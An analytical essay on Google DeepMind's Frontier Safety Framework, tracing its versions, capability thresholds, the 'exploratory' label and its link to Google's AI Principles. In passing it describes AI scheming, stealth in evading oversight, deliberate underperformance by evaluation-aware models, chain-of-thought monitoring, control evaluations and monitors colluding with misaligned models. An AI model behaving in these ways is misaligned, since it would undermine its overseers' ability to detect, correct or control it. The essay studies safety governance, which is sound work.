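# How Google DeepMind presents its Frontier Safety Framework as exploratory research

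## What the Frontier Safety Framework is and how it works

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of procedures that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses to detect and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Google published the first version in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and is twenty pages long. It covers a narrow group of harms: help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI development that slips out of human control. Google handles other model risks through its broader responsibility and safety practices.

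On its safety page, Google DeepMind uses "frontier models" for its most powerful foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can do many kinds of work. The glossary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds Google's other models in general reasoning and in the ability to act on its own. The threshold therefore rises as Google releases stronger models, so a model that qualified in 2024 may not qualify now.

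Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. Google was the third frontier company to adopt a document of this kind, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms have all published frameworks, describes their common parts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers identify the main risks, set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards when it has.

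Developers write such a framework in advance because the dangerous model may not exist yet. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said the risks were beyond the reach of the models of the day and hoped that working on the framework would help Google prepare. One reason Google published the framework is that it holds that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer near the frontier adopts them, so it wants other companies to see the framework and agree on standards.

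### The harms and their thresholds

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to a severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe", so the gap between a TCL and a CCL depends on the scenarios used to set them.

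Misuse risk is the risk that people with harmful aims exploit a model's dangerous abilities, whether through a released product or a stolen copy. Google sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the CBRN CCL, "uplift level 1", when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in Google's reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" means help beyond what those people could manage without generative AI. A lower CBRN threshold, a TCL, covers attacks that would do significant harm. The cyber CCL uses similar wording for high-impact cyber attacks. The harmful manipulation CCL, which Google still marks as exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings.

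Machine-learning research and development (ML R&D) risk arises when models speed up or take over the work of building AI, which could leave society less able to manage AI risks of every kind. Google sets two CCLs for this risk. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when its use has already led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. A CBRN threshold describes what a model could do, so testers can look for it before anyone is harmed, but a model meets the acceleration threshold only after its use has sped up AI progress inside the company.

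Misalignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and interferes with their attempts to direct, modify or shut it down. Google's threshold for this is the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Version 3.1 has no separate CCL for misalignment. Google instead treats the two ML R&D thresholds as the points at which misalignment could also do severe harm.

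### One model on its way to release

Suppose that Google trains a new model, here called Larch, which turns out to be strong in biology.

Google identified risks before Larch existed. It surveys the harms that its models could cause, decides which could be significant or severe, and writes scenarios for them. For CBRN threats, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes scenarios that staff assembled from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. Google called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain, because historical and empirical data were lacking, and used them to rank scenarios and get a rough idea of scale. The threshold that Larch will face is therefore uncertain too.

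Before Google gives anyone outside the company access to Larch, staff carry out a critical capability assessment. It centres on early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a CCL or TCL. Testers try to draw out the most Larch can do by giving it scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and extra computing power, because outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than Google puts into assessing it. For ML R&D, however, Google doubts that anyone would try much harder than its own researchers. It may also use records of its own progress as evidence in that area.

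Google DeepMind published an example of such tests in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper on "scheming", which means a model knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim at odds with its developer's. The researchers tested whether models could work out and apply facts about their deployment, and whether they could reason their way around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment. This argument assumes that the model tries its best, and a model that recognises a test might not. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest frontier model, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

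Larch does well on the biology tests and passes an alert threshold. Google sets these thresholds somewhat below each CCL so that it has warning if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Passing one does not establish that the model is dangerous. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces a passage in which Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, passed the cyber alert threshold but fell short of the uplift that the CCL requires.

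After the alert, Google must examine Larch more closely, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and form a response plan. Most response plans consist of safeguards. But if the experts find that the risk remains acceptable and Larch is still far from the CCL, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold.

Suppose they leave it where it is and Google goes on training. After each round of post-training, in which developers refine a model's behaviour, staff check whether Larch has gained meaningful new abilities. If Google believes a gain could undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable, it runs a second full assessment. This time Larch reaches CBRN uplift level 1. If it had reached no threshold, Google would have deemed the risk acceptable without further steps.

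Google now needs two kinds of safeguard. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can remove the built-in protections and run the model freely. Google grades security on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For Larch it recommends "security level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. These measures may include background checks, sealed environments for untrusted inputs and round-the-clock incident response. Google does not recommend a higher level because the people who would gain most from Larch are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights. It recommends level 3 for the ML R&D acceleration threshold and level 4 for automation, where a stolen model could help a thief build stronger ones.

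Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model. For a misuse threshold, Google may train Larch to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, suspend accounts, verify users, pay outsiders to find flaws and patch "jailbreaks", the prompts that get around a model's refusals. For ML R&D and misalignment risks, the safeguards rely more on auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can access.

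A residual risk assessment then estimates the danger that remains with these safeguards in place. Google may consider:

- how well the safeguards work under testing, and what would happen if someone circumvented them;
- how widely it plans to release the model;
- how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and with what results;
- what other companies' public models already allow.

The last of these concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If a rival's model offers the same help in biology with weaker protections, Google may judge that releasing Larch adds little risk.

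Because Larch has reached a CCL and not just a TCL, Google must also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks tied to the CCL have fallen to an acceptable level. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering. For misuse, Google's examples of what a safety case may draw on largely repeat the factors in the residual risk assessment. The safety case mostly adds structure, by connecting these factors in an argument that a reviewer can examine step by step and whose weak steps they can challenge.

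The file then goes to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name. This body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Larch can go on general release only if it is. For a misuse threshold, this review of deployment safeguards covers only external release, so Google could keep developing Larch and using it internally in the meantime. For an ML R&D threshold, the review would also cover high-risk internal uses, such as having the model automate AI research. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, which frontierrisk calls thin. It is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews.

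If the answer is yes, Google releases Larch and watches for incidents. If the safety case changes materially, it goes back to the governance function. Separately, if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities.

Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report Google published in October 2026, is a real counterpart to Larch. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the report's main finding that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information and the stealth TCL. Google put safeguards in place in response, even though this finding is weaker than a finding that the model had reached those levels. On AI research, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some components are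 becoming automated. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models were, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

### The four versions

Google has published the framework four times:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024: Google set CCLs in four domains (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D) and aimed to have the framework fully in operation by early 2025.
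- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025: after applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, as Google DeepMind (2025) reported, the company addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, alongside misuse, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025: Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a CCL for harmful manipulation, more protocols for misaligned models that resist control, and safety case reviews for large-scale internal use of advanced ML R&D models.
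- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026: Google introduced TCLs, merged misalignment with ML R&D, raised the recommended security for the three misuse domains to level 2+, and added the governance section and a glossary.

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind lists no later version on its safety page, and the Argon assessments in October use version 3.1's thresholds. The trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, was still reporting the version's changes as news on 23 September 2026.

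The framework is now a factor in whether Google releases its strongest models. When the company introduced it, Dragan and colleagues wrote, "The Framework is exploratory and we expect it to evolve significantly". They expected to learn from using it, from a better understanding of the risks, and from work with industry, academia and government.

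## What the word "exploratory" covers in each version

Google has applied the word "exploratory" to the whole framework, to a single section and to a single threshold. Applied to the whole framework, the word means that Google will revise the rules, which apply in the meantime. The section is the one on misalignment in version 3.0, which Google also called "illustrative only", so it contained no binding rules. The threshold is the harmful manipulation CCL, which otherwise works like the other misuse thresholds.

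| Version | Google's description of the whole framework | Parts that Google singles out as exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "exploratory and based on preliminary research" | None. Misaligned AI appears only as possible future work |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "exploratory and based on early research" | The section on deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "based on early and evolving research" | The misalignment section and the harmful manipulation CCL |
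| 3.1 (April 2026) | "based on early and evolving research" | The harmful manipulation CCL |

### The caveat on the whole framework

Google DeepMind calls the framework exploratory twice in version 1.0, once in the introduction and once above a list of future work. The description fit because Google was still piloting the framework, had not yet decided which safeguards each CCL would require, and described its menu of deployment safeguards as illustrative. In their announcement, Dragan and colleagues called the underlying research "nascent and progressing quickly".

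Although the caveat let Google change its rules, Google wrote that in the meantime it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Most of the document was less firm, which left it unclear how many rules there were. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety plans, pointed out in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024) that Google used the word "aim" a lot and never used "commit", and that it gave no procedure for amending the framework.

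A senior DeepMind staff member replied under the post that DeepMind preferred "to try it out for a while and iron out any issues", because the science was young and best practice would change. The staff member was probably Rohin Shah, who helped develop the framework, as another commenter calls them Rohin. Later that year, DeepMind's safety team gave the same reason in a summary of its work (Google DeepMind, 2024) and conceded that critics were right about the lack of commitments. When the team posted the summary on the forum LessWrong as *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a reader called the lack of commitments "really alarming" and compared Google's plans to a list of vague IOUs.

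The science is at an early stage, which is a good reason to expect the thresholds to change. It is a weaker reason for Google to leave open what it will do when a model crosses the thresholds it has already published, since a company can follow a rule for a year and then replace it.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind kept the caveat and added a stronger condition, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In version 3.0, it dropped both the condition and the word "exploratory" as a description of the whole framework. Dropping the word changed little by itself, because Google DeepMind kept the sentences that had followed it, which say that it may change its approach and expects the framework to evolve substantially. The company's public web page, *Frontier safety*, gives a firmer impression. It calls the framework a "rigorous, proactive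 system" and mentions only that the company will keep developing it as new risks emerge.

### The first instrumental-reasoning threshold

The definition of one threshold has barely changed across three versions, which makes it a good test of what the label "exploratory" does. In version 2.0 Google called the threshold Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Instrumental reasoning is working out which steps would serve a goal, and for a misaligned model those steps could include hiding from its overseers. Google now calls it the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, the threshold for models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. Almost the only change to the definition is in the description of situational awareness, where Google replaced "work out" with "discover".

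**Version 2.0.** Google called the section exploratory and took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was, but it still paired the threshold with a safeguard, automated monitoring. A separate system reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer, and looks for signs that the model is working against its overseers. Google DeepMind wrote that it believed this to be "an effective mitigation". In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, explained some of the intuition by comparing the new reasoning models to a pupil who has to explain their thinking in an exam.

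Google also sketched how a developer could tell whether the safeguard was enough. The developer would write a safety case arguing either that the model could not substantially undermine human control or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. To support the claim about the monitor, the developer would run a control evaluation, in which testers attack the safeguards to see whether they would hold against a model trying to get round them. Once neither claim held, the model had reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, for which Google had no safeguard yet and was still doing research.

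An exploratory section could therefore contain a threshold, a safeguard and a test for when the safeguard had failed, but it was not a rule. Google addressed its advice on safety cases to AI developers in general, as something it expected "looking forward", and elsewhere in the document it said only that monitoring "may be applied".

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept both levels but weakened almost everything attached to them. Monitoring became "one possible mitigation", which Google might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. Google removed the safety cases and control evaluations from the section. It recommended no security level and set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable, explaining that the thresholds were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". In a footnote, it also left misalignment out of its list of domains where severe risks were most likely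 to arise, because of the domain's "exploratory nature".

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, had become good enough at evading basic oversight to reach a CCL under version 3.0, but had reached no other CCL. Google deemed models that reached no CCL acceptable and had rules for models that reached a misuse or ML R&D CCL, but it had written no rule for the one Larch reached. Google could still have monitored Larch, and its general safety practices would still have applied, but the framework did not require anyone to review this danger before release.

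Google did have some rules that covered misalignment. If Larch had also sped up AI research enough to reach an ML R&D CCL, it would have needed a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use, and Google could have weighed its tendency towards misalignment in the safety case. Flynn and colleagues presented this as the main advance, citing the danger of "undirected action" by models at those levels and the likelihood that developers would build such models into their own work. They described the exploratory approach as a feature of the previous version. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* accordingly reported that Google had moved "beyond exploratory measures" on misalignment. This was true of the ML R&D thresholds, but the misalignment section still had "Exploratory Approach" in its heading.

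Under version 3.1, if Larch reached the same threshold today, Google DeepMind would have to assess the residual risk before external release or high-risk internal use, and the governance function would have to find that risk acceptable. Larch would meet the deployment test if Google DeepMind judged either that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of significant harm or that Larch was very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind would then repeat the assessment periodically. If it finds that internal use is too risky without extra safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, version 3.1 states that "these will be applied", where version 3.0 used "may" instead of "will".

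Google promoted the threshold only to a TCL, a lower grade. Google therefore does not have to write a safety case for it, Google's aim of informing governments does not apply, and Google recommends no particular security level as long as it judges the existing security adequate. frontierrisk calls the threshold's definition "notably vague", says it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it, and considers it arguably the most important TCL to get right. Google has published tests of stealth and situational awareness, but the framework sets no score that would count as reaching the level.

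### The tag on harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added the harmful manipulation critical capability level (CCL) in version 3.0 and named it "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". In a note above the threshold, Google DeepMind calls research into manipulation as a severe risk "nascent" and says it may substantially change both the CCL and its assessment of the risk. Version 3.1 keeps both the note and the "exploratory" label.

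Google still recommends security for a model that reaches the exploratory manipulation threshold, and in both versions the recommended level is the same as for the other misuse thresholds. Google does not consider higher, very costly levels of security worthwhile, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

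If Larch reached the manipulation CCL, Google would have to take the same steps as for the CBRN one, because Google DeepMind makes no exception for the threshold it labels exploratory. Manipulation is also one of the four domains for which it has written specific risk scenarios. The warning that this threshold may change adds little, since Google says it expects all its misuse thresholds to evolve.

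The research's immaturity may matter more at the testing stage, because these duties begin only when Google judges that a model has reached or come close to the CCL. If the science of measuring manipulation is young, that judgement is less reliable, and if Google wrongly decided that a model was not close to the CCL, the duties would not begin. Flynn and colleagues acknowledged the need for better measurement and promised to invest more in it, but did not mention the "exploratory" tag.

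### Maturity or exemption

By Google's account, "exploratory" marks the parts where the research is least settled. In version 3.0 it cited the "nascency" of its approach to misalignment to explain why that section was illustrative, and less than seven months later it gave the first threshold an acceptance process. Some later evidence fits this account. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that DeepMind's safety team now concentrates more on getting its work into production. They also had the impression that the team had moved the field away from beliefs such as that a model's written chain of thought often does not reflect how it reached its answer. If they are right, monitoring is more reliable than it seemed in 2025 and it makes sense to rely on it in a working process, though they are assessing their own team's influence.

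A more suspicious reading is that the label lets Google take credit for naming a grave risk without committing to anything in particular. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, Google DeepMind called its approach to deceptive alignment "industry leading" without repeating that the section was exploratory. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a recruitment post for the safety team, presented the updated framework as the first policy to address deceptive alignment and as an example of how Google could help build norms for other developers. Google's next version of the framework reduced the section to an illustration.

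Version 3.0 contains the strongest evidence for this reading. In it, Google used the word "nascent" for the research on manipulation and, in effect, for its approach to misalignment. Yet it gave manipulation a security level, a safety case and a review before release, and gave the misalignment thresholds none of these. The newness of the research therefore cannot fully explain the difference.

Part of the difference may have a fairly innocent explanation. Manipulation is a form of misuse, and Google already had a process for misuse, with safeguards such as refusals and account suspensions that carry over from one kind of harm to another. For misalignment, it would have had to develop new criteria for models that might behave differently when tested. Google may also have thought its ML R&D thresholds were the better place to deal with the severe cases, which is consistent with the grading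 in version 3.1. But neither reason explains why Google withdrew the safety cases and control evaluations it had described in version 2.0. If the "exploratory" label tracked only maturity, Google would have loosened the rules only if the research had gone backwards or it had lost confidence in monitoring, and it announced neither.

Google DeepMind's public explanations do not address these points. Tom Lue, its general counsel, told Semafor that evaluations and safeguards had to evolve because models were gaining abilities while in use and were beginning to act as agents. That is a reason to revise the framework often, but it doesn't explain why one part should be exempt from rules that cover another. Flynn and colleagues did not discuss the phrase "illustrative only" or the missing acceptance criteria. For version 3.1, Google added a short note to their post that covers TCLs and the more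 detailed risk process but not misalignment. frontierrisk presumes that Google merged misalignment with ML R&D because the two have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. New laws may also have influenced the timing.

Whatever Google's motive, the label "exploratory" in effect served as an exemption for the misalignment thresholds in version 3.0, though for manipulation it is simply a description. The exemption covered models that could evade oversight but could not yet greatly accelerate AI research, and version 3.1 has mostly ended it. However, Google also removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the only threshold for a model that could undermine human control even while a monitor was reading its reasoning. Google DeepMind does not list the removal in its record of changes. Google would now have to weigh such an ability in its residual risk assessment, but unless the model also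 reached an ML R&D threshold, it would go through the same process as a model that the monitor could catch.

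## How the framework fits under Google's AI Principles and its approach to AGI safety

Google connects the Frontier Safety Framework to its AI Principles and to a long research paper from April 2025 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The Principles briefly state what the whole company wants from AI and how it intends to build it, the framework sets procedures, and the paper lays out a research strategy. If all of Google's promises are in the Principles, it can rewrite the framework without breaking any of them.

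Google published its first AI Principles in June 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, a programme in which the company developed AI for the US military to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition to end the partnership and dozens resigned, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

The research paper is Shah, Irpan and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its thirty authors include Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn, who also wrote announcements of the framework. So some of the same people have described Google's safety work as research and as company procedure.

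### How Google links the documents

Dragan and colleagues made the clearest link between the framework and the AI Principles when they introduced the framework in May 2024. They wrote that the Principles "commit us to pursuing widespread benefit while mitigating risks", and that measures such as the framework would ensure that Google's practices "continue to meet these commitments".

Google's later wording is looser than the 2024 claim that the framework ensures Google keeps its commitments. Version 3.1 opens by stating that the framework enables Google to develop and deploy AI "consistent with our AI Principles", and version 3.0 has almost the same sentence. *Our AI Principles*, Google's web page for the current text, says that the Principles "inform" the framework. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* describes using the framework "alongside" the Principles. Google may not have chosen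 these words with much care.

The framework and the research paper cite each other, but the link is thin. In footnotes to the lists of safeguards in versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind cites section 5 of the paper for misuse and section 6 for misalignment. In the paper, Shah and colleagues cite the framework as the way Google DeepMind puts its misuse strategy into practice.

The framework's basic design of thresholds, tests and response plans predates the paper, as Google had already published two versions of the framework. The paper explains this design, which Google was already using, and adds detail on the safeguards, including some that are not in the framework's own lists. For example, Shah and colleagues discuss removing a dangerous ability from a model, which they say nobody has yet managed reliably and which might spoil too many good uses. They also discuss using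 AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

### What the AGI safety paper leaves open

Shah and colleagues call their approach "exploratory" and describe it as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". Five months later, Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework that cited their paper. That version no longer called the framework as a whole exploratory, even though part of it now relied on work that the researchers still considered provisional.

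The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold open and write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. Google still has to make that decision itself whenever it sets a CCL.

To make the discussion concrete, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" considers a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves out superintelligence and goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons and learns during use. It also leaves out governance, but describes it as at least as important as the technical work. One reason governance matters, which Google also gives in the framework, is that a developer's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can switch to a rival's less protected model.

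Shah and colleagues say their approach has to be provisional because it involves acting before the evidence is in. They call this problem the evidence dilemma, a term from the first International AI Safety Report. For most risks of a new technology, they favour "observe and mitigate", in which developers release the technology in stages, watch for harm and tighten safeguards where it appears, because rules that come too early can do more damage than they prevent. Their example is the airline industry, where deregulation brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

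Developers cannot treat severe harms this way, because waiting for the first incident would be too dangerous. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to use theory to rule this out. But developers that act early have little evidence, and their precautions may be unworkable, excessive or needless.

The researchers propose research and safeguards now for risks where they can foresee how the dangerous ability might arise, and they wait for more evidence on the rest. For example, they plan for models that speed up AI development by doing the kind of research that people do, but they put off planning for models that edit their own weights.

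The evidence dilemma is a good reason for the framework to change over time, since evidence on the deferred risks will come later, but it does not justify waiting on a risk that a developer already foresees. Shah and colleagues put misalignment among the risks to work on now, yet the misalignment section in version 3.0, which Google DeepMind published five months later, was only illustrative. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the researchers count a research programme as a way of addressing a risk. Still, the evidence dilemma cannot explain why Google had a procedure for one foreseeable risk and not for another.

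**The assumptions.** The paper rests on five assumptions:

- developers will go on building frontier AI in broadly the way they do now;
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level;
- nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, though 2030 is plausible;
- AI that does research could set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress;
- general capabilities will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually.

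The framework depends most on the assumption that capabilities will not jump suddenly. Alert thresholds give useful warning only if models approach each CCL gradually. If one training run took a model from well below the alert threshold to well above the CCL, the first warning would come after the model was already dangerous. Google would still assess the model before external release, but it would have lost its time to prepare.

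Shah and colleagues expect progress to be gradual relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems multiplied the research effort, a great deal could happen in a month. Google DeepMind makes some allowance for this in version 3.1 of the framework, where it says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin.

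The researchers also explain what would follow if they were wrong about how developers will build AI. If progress within the current approach stalled, much of their research would matter less, but there would also be less danger. If a different approach replaced it, many of their plans would no longer be suitable, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the rest. This explanation is more informative than the framework's general warning that Google DeepMind may change its approach as it gains experience, because readers can check whether progress has stalled or the approach has been replaced.

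Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to which kind of safeguard would help. A mistake is harm that the AI causes without knowing it, such as when a system running a power grid overloads a line that needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

The paper deals with misuse and misalignment. The researchers think ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. Google built the framework around roughly the same two risks, misuse and misalignment, but it also gives structural risk as a reason for its ML R&D thresholds. The sections of the paper that Google cites for safeguards were not written to address structural risk, though Shah and colleagues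 expect some of their technical work to help with it, for instance by giving regulators better ways to shape how models behave.

The paper also shows how much a safety case can establish at present. Testers judge misuse safeguards by attacking them and seeing how far they get. Shah and colleagues write that these attacks can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help out of a model, but that more research is needed to relate this to overall risk. A safety case for Larch, the imaginary model strong in biology, would have to make that connection, because Google must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

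In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought that a safety case for misalignment could still rest on a model's inability to do severe harm, but that this argument "may stop applying soon". In October 2026, Google found that it could not rule out Gemini 4 Argon approaching the stealth threshold, which suggests that the argument is getting weaker. The alternatives are less developed. A developer that relies on monitors must show that the monitors, which may be AI systems, would not cooperate with a misaligned model. The researchers say they are far from being able to certify a model as safe by understanding how it works inside.

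### Google's "research-driven approach"

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the February edition of its annual account of responsible AI, uses a related description for the whole company, "a research-driven approach to AI risk and governance". This approach includes looking for emerging risks in new kinds of product, such as robots and AI agents. The report lists policies and frameworks as a separate layer of governance, and includes the Frontier Safety Framework there as a way to manage the "more nascent risks" of frontier models. A later chapter on research presents the 2025 AGI paper as a "proactive approach" to building AGI, but omits the researchers' warning that it is exploratory.

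"Research-driven" is a claim about how Google learns of risks. In its previous report, Google (2025) made the same claim in more detail, writing that its risk research, which it had published in more than 300 papers, "directly informs" its classification of risks, its tests before launch and its safeguards. A company could do all of this and still treat the resulting rules as fixed until it formally replaced them, so readers can infer little from the phrase about how provisional the framework is.

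Elsewhere in the 2026 report, Google treats the framework as a working standard. It calls the framework central to the release of Gemini 3, and writes that testing by outside organisations "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in it. Yet in the same report Google calls the manipulation threshold a "research" CCL, though the term in the framework is "exploratory". Google seems comfortable describing the framework as both a standard and research, and most of it can be both, since a company can follow a rule while studying whether it is a good one.

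The report also names bodies that the framework does not mention. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI, "building on our AI Principles". Google does not say whether either is the "governance function" that would decide on a model like Larch, though the Launch Review forum's job sounds closer.

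### The Principles before and after February 2025

When chief executive Sundar Pichai announced the Principles in 2018, Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In February 2026, after Google had rewritten the Principles, Richardson and King's *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* called them "north star standards that guide" the same activities.

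| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Seven objectives, and four kinds of application that Google "will not" pursue | Three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress |
| Benefits and risks | Google will proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same test, now under "bold innovation" |
| Safety | Strong practices to "avoid" unintended results that create risks of harm | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate" unintended or harmful outcomes |
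| Weapons | No technology whose main purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to align with them |

Google published the new Principles on 4 February 2025, the same day as version 2.0 of the framework. It announced both in one post, *Responsible AI*, with the Principles directly after the framework. In the post, Google does not mention that it had removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Bloomberg's reporters identified the missing passage from screenshots of the old page, and when they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google gave the news agency AFP the same answer, according to Fortune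 (2025).

In the post, Google gives several reasons for the revision. AI has become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization have published principles, so companies can look to common standards. Google has also learned more about AI's potential and its risks. Finally, it cites global competition for leadership in AI. It argues that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security.

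Only one of these reasons is about learning, and Google does not say what it had learned that made the old pledges wrong. The spread of general-purpose AI is not a convincing reason to drop the weapons pledge either, because the pledge covered only technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people. The pledge also did not stop Google from working with the armed forces, since Pichai wrote in his post that the company would continue to do so in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The national security argument fits the removal best, but Google does not connect the two.

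*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, called the revision a broken promise and cited a report that Google had replaced the old pledges with vague language. Kelleher's headline had called the original pledge vague too. But the 2018 text was precise enough for people to see in 2025 that something specific had been removed, and a removal from the new text would be harder to spot.

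A more favourable reading is that Google moved its detailed limits out of the Principles and into documents better suited to them. According to the post, Google's product policies and terms of use still contain prohibitions, and version 2.0 of the framework had new procedures for security and misuse. Neither the policies nor the framework clearly replaces the weapons pledge, which restricted what Google itself would design and deploy. Product policies mainly restrict what customers do, and the framework restricts what outsiders could do with a model they can access or have stolen.

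### Whether the commitments are in the Principles

Google does not argue outright that it may change the framework freely because its real commitments lie elsewhere, but its wording supports such an argument:

- Google's commitments on AI are in the AI Principles.
- The framework is only a means of meeting those commitments.
- A company that replaces one means with another has not broken its commitment.

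Suppose Google rewrote its threshold for biological weapons so that Larch fell just below it and no longer needed a safety case. On this argument, Google would not have broken a promise as long as it still believed the benefits of releasing Larch substantially outweighed the risks.

In May 2024 it was reasonable to look for Google's commitments in the Principles. Dragan and colleagues explicitly located them there, and a copy of Google's *AI Principles* from that month begins by describing the Principles as "our commitment to developing technology responsibly". However, that copy also ends its list of banned applications with a warning that the list "may evolve", which Pichai's post did not contain. Less than nine months later Google had removed the list, and the revised text of *AI Principles* does not use the word "commitment".

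The Principles have therefore been no more stable than the framework, and Google has been less open about changing them. It numbers each version of the framework, and version 3.1 lists the main changes, though the list has gaps. For the Principles, it added a line to the top of the 2018 post saying it had made updates.

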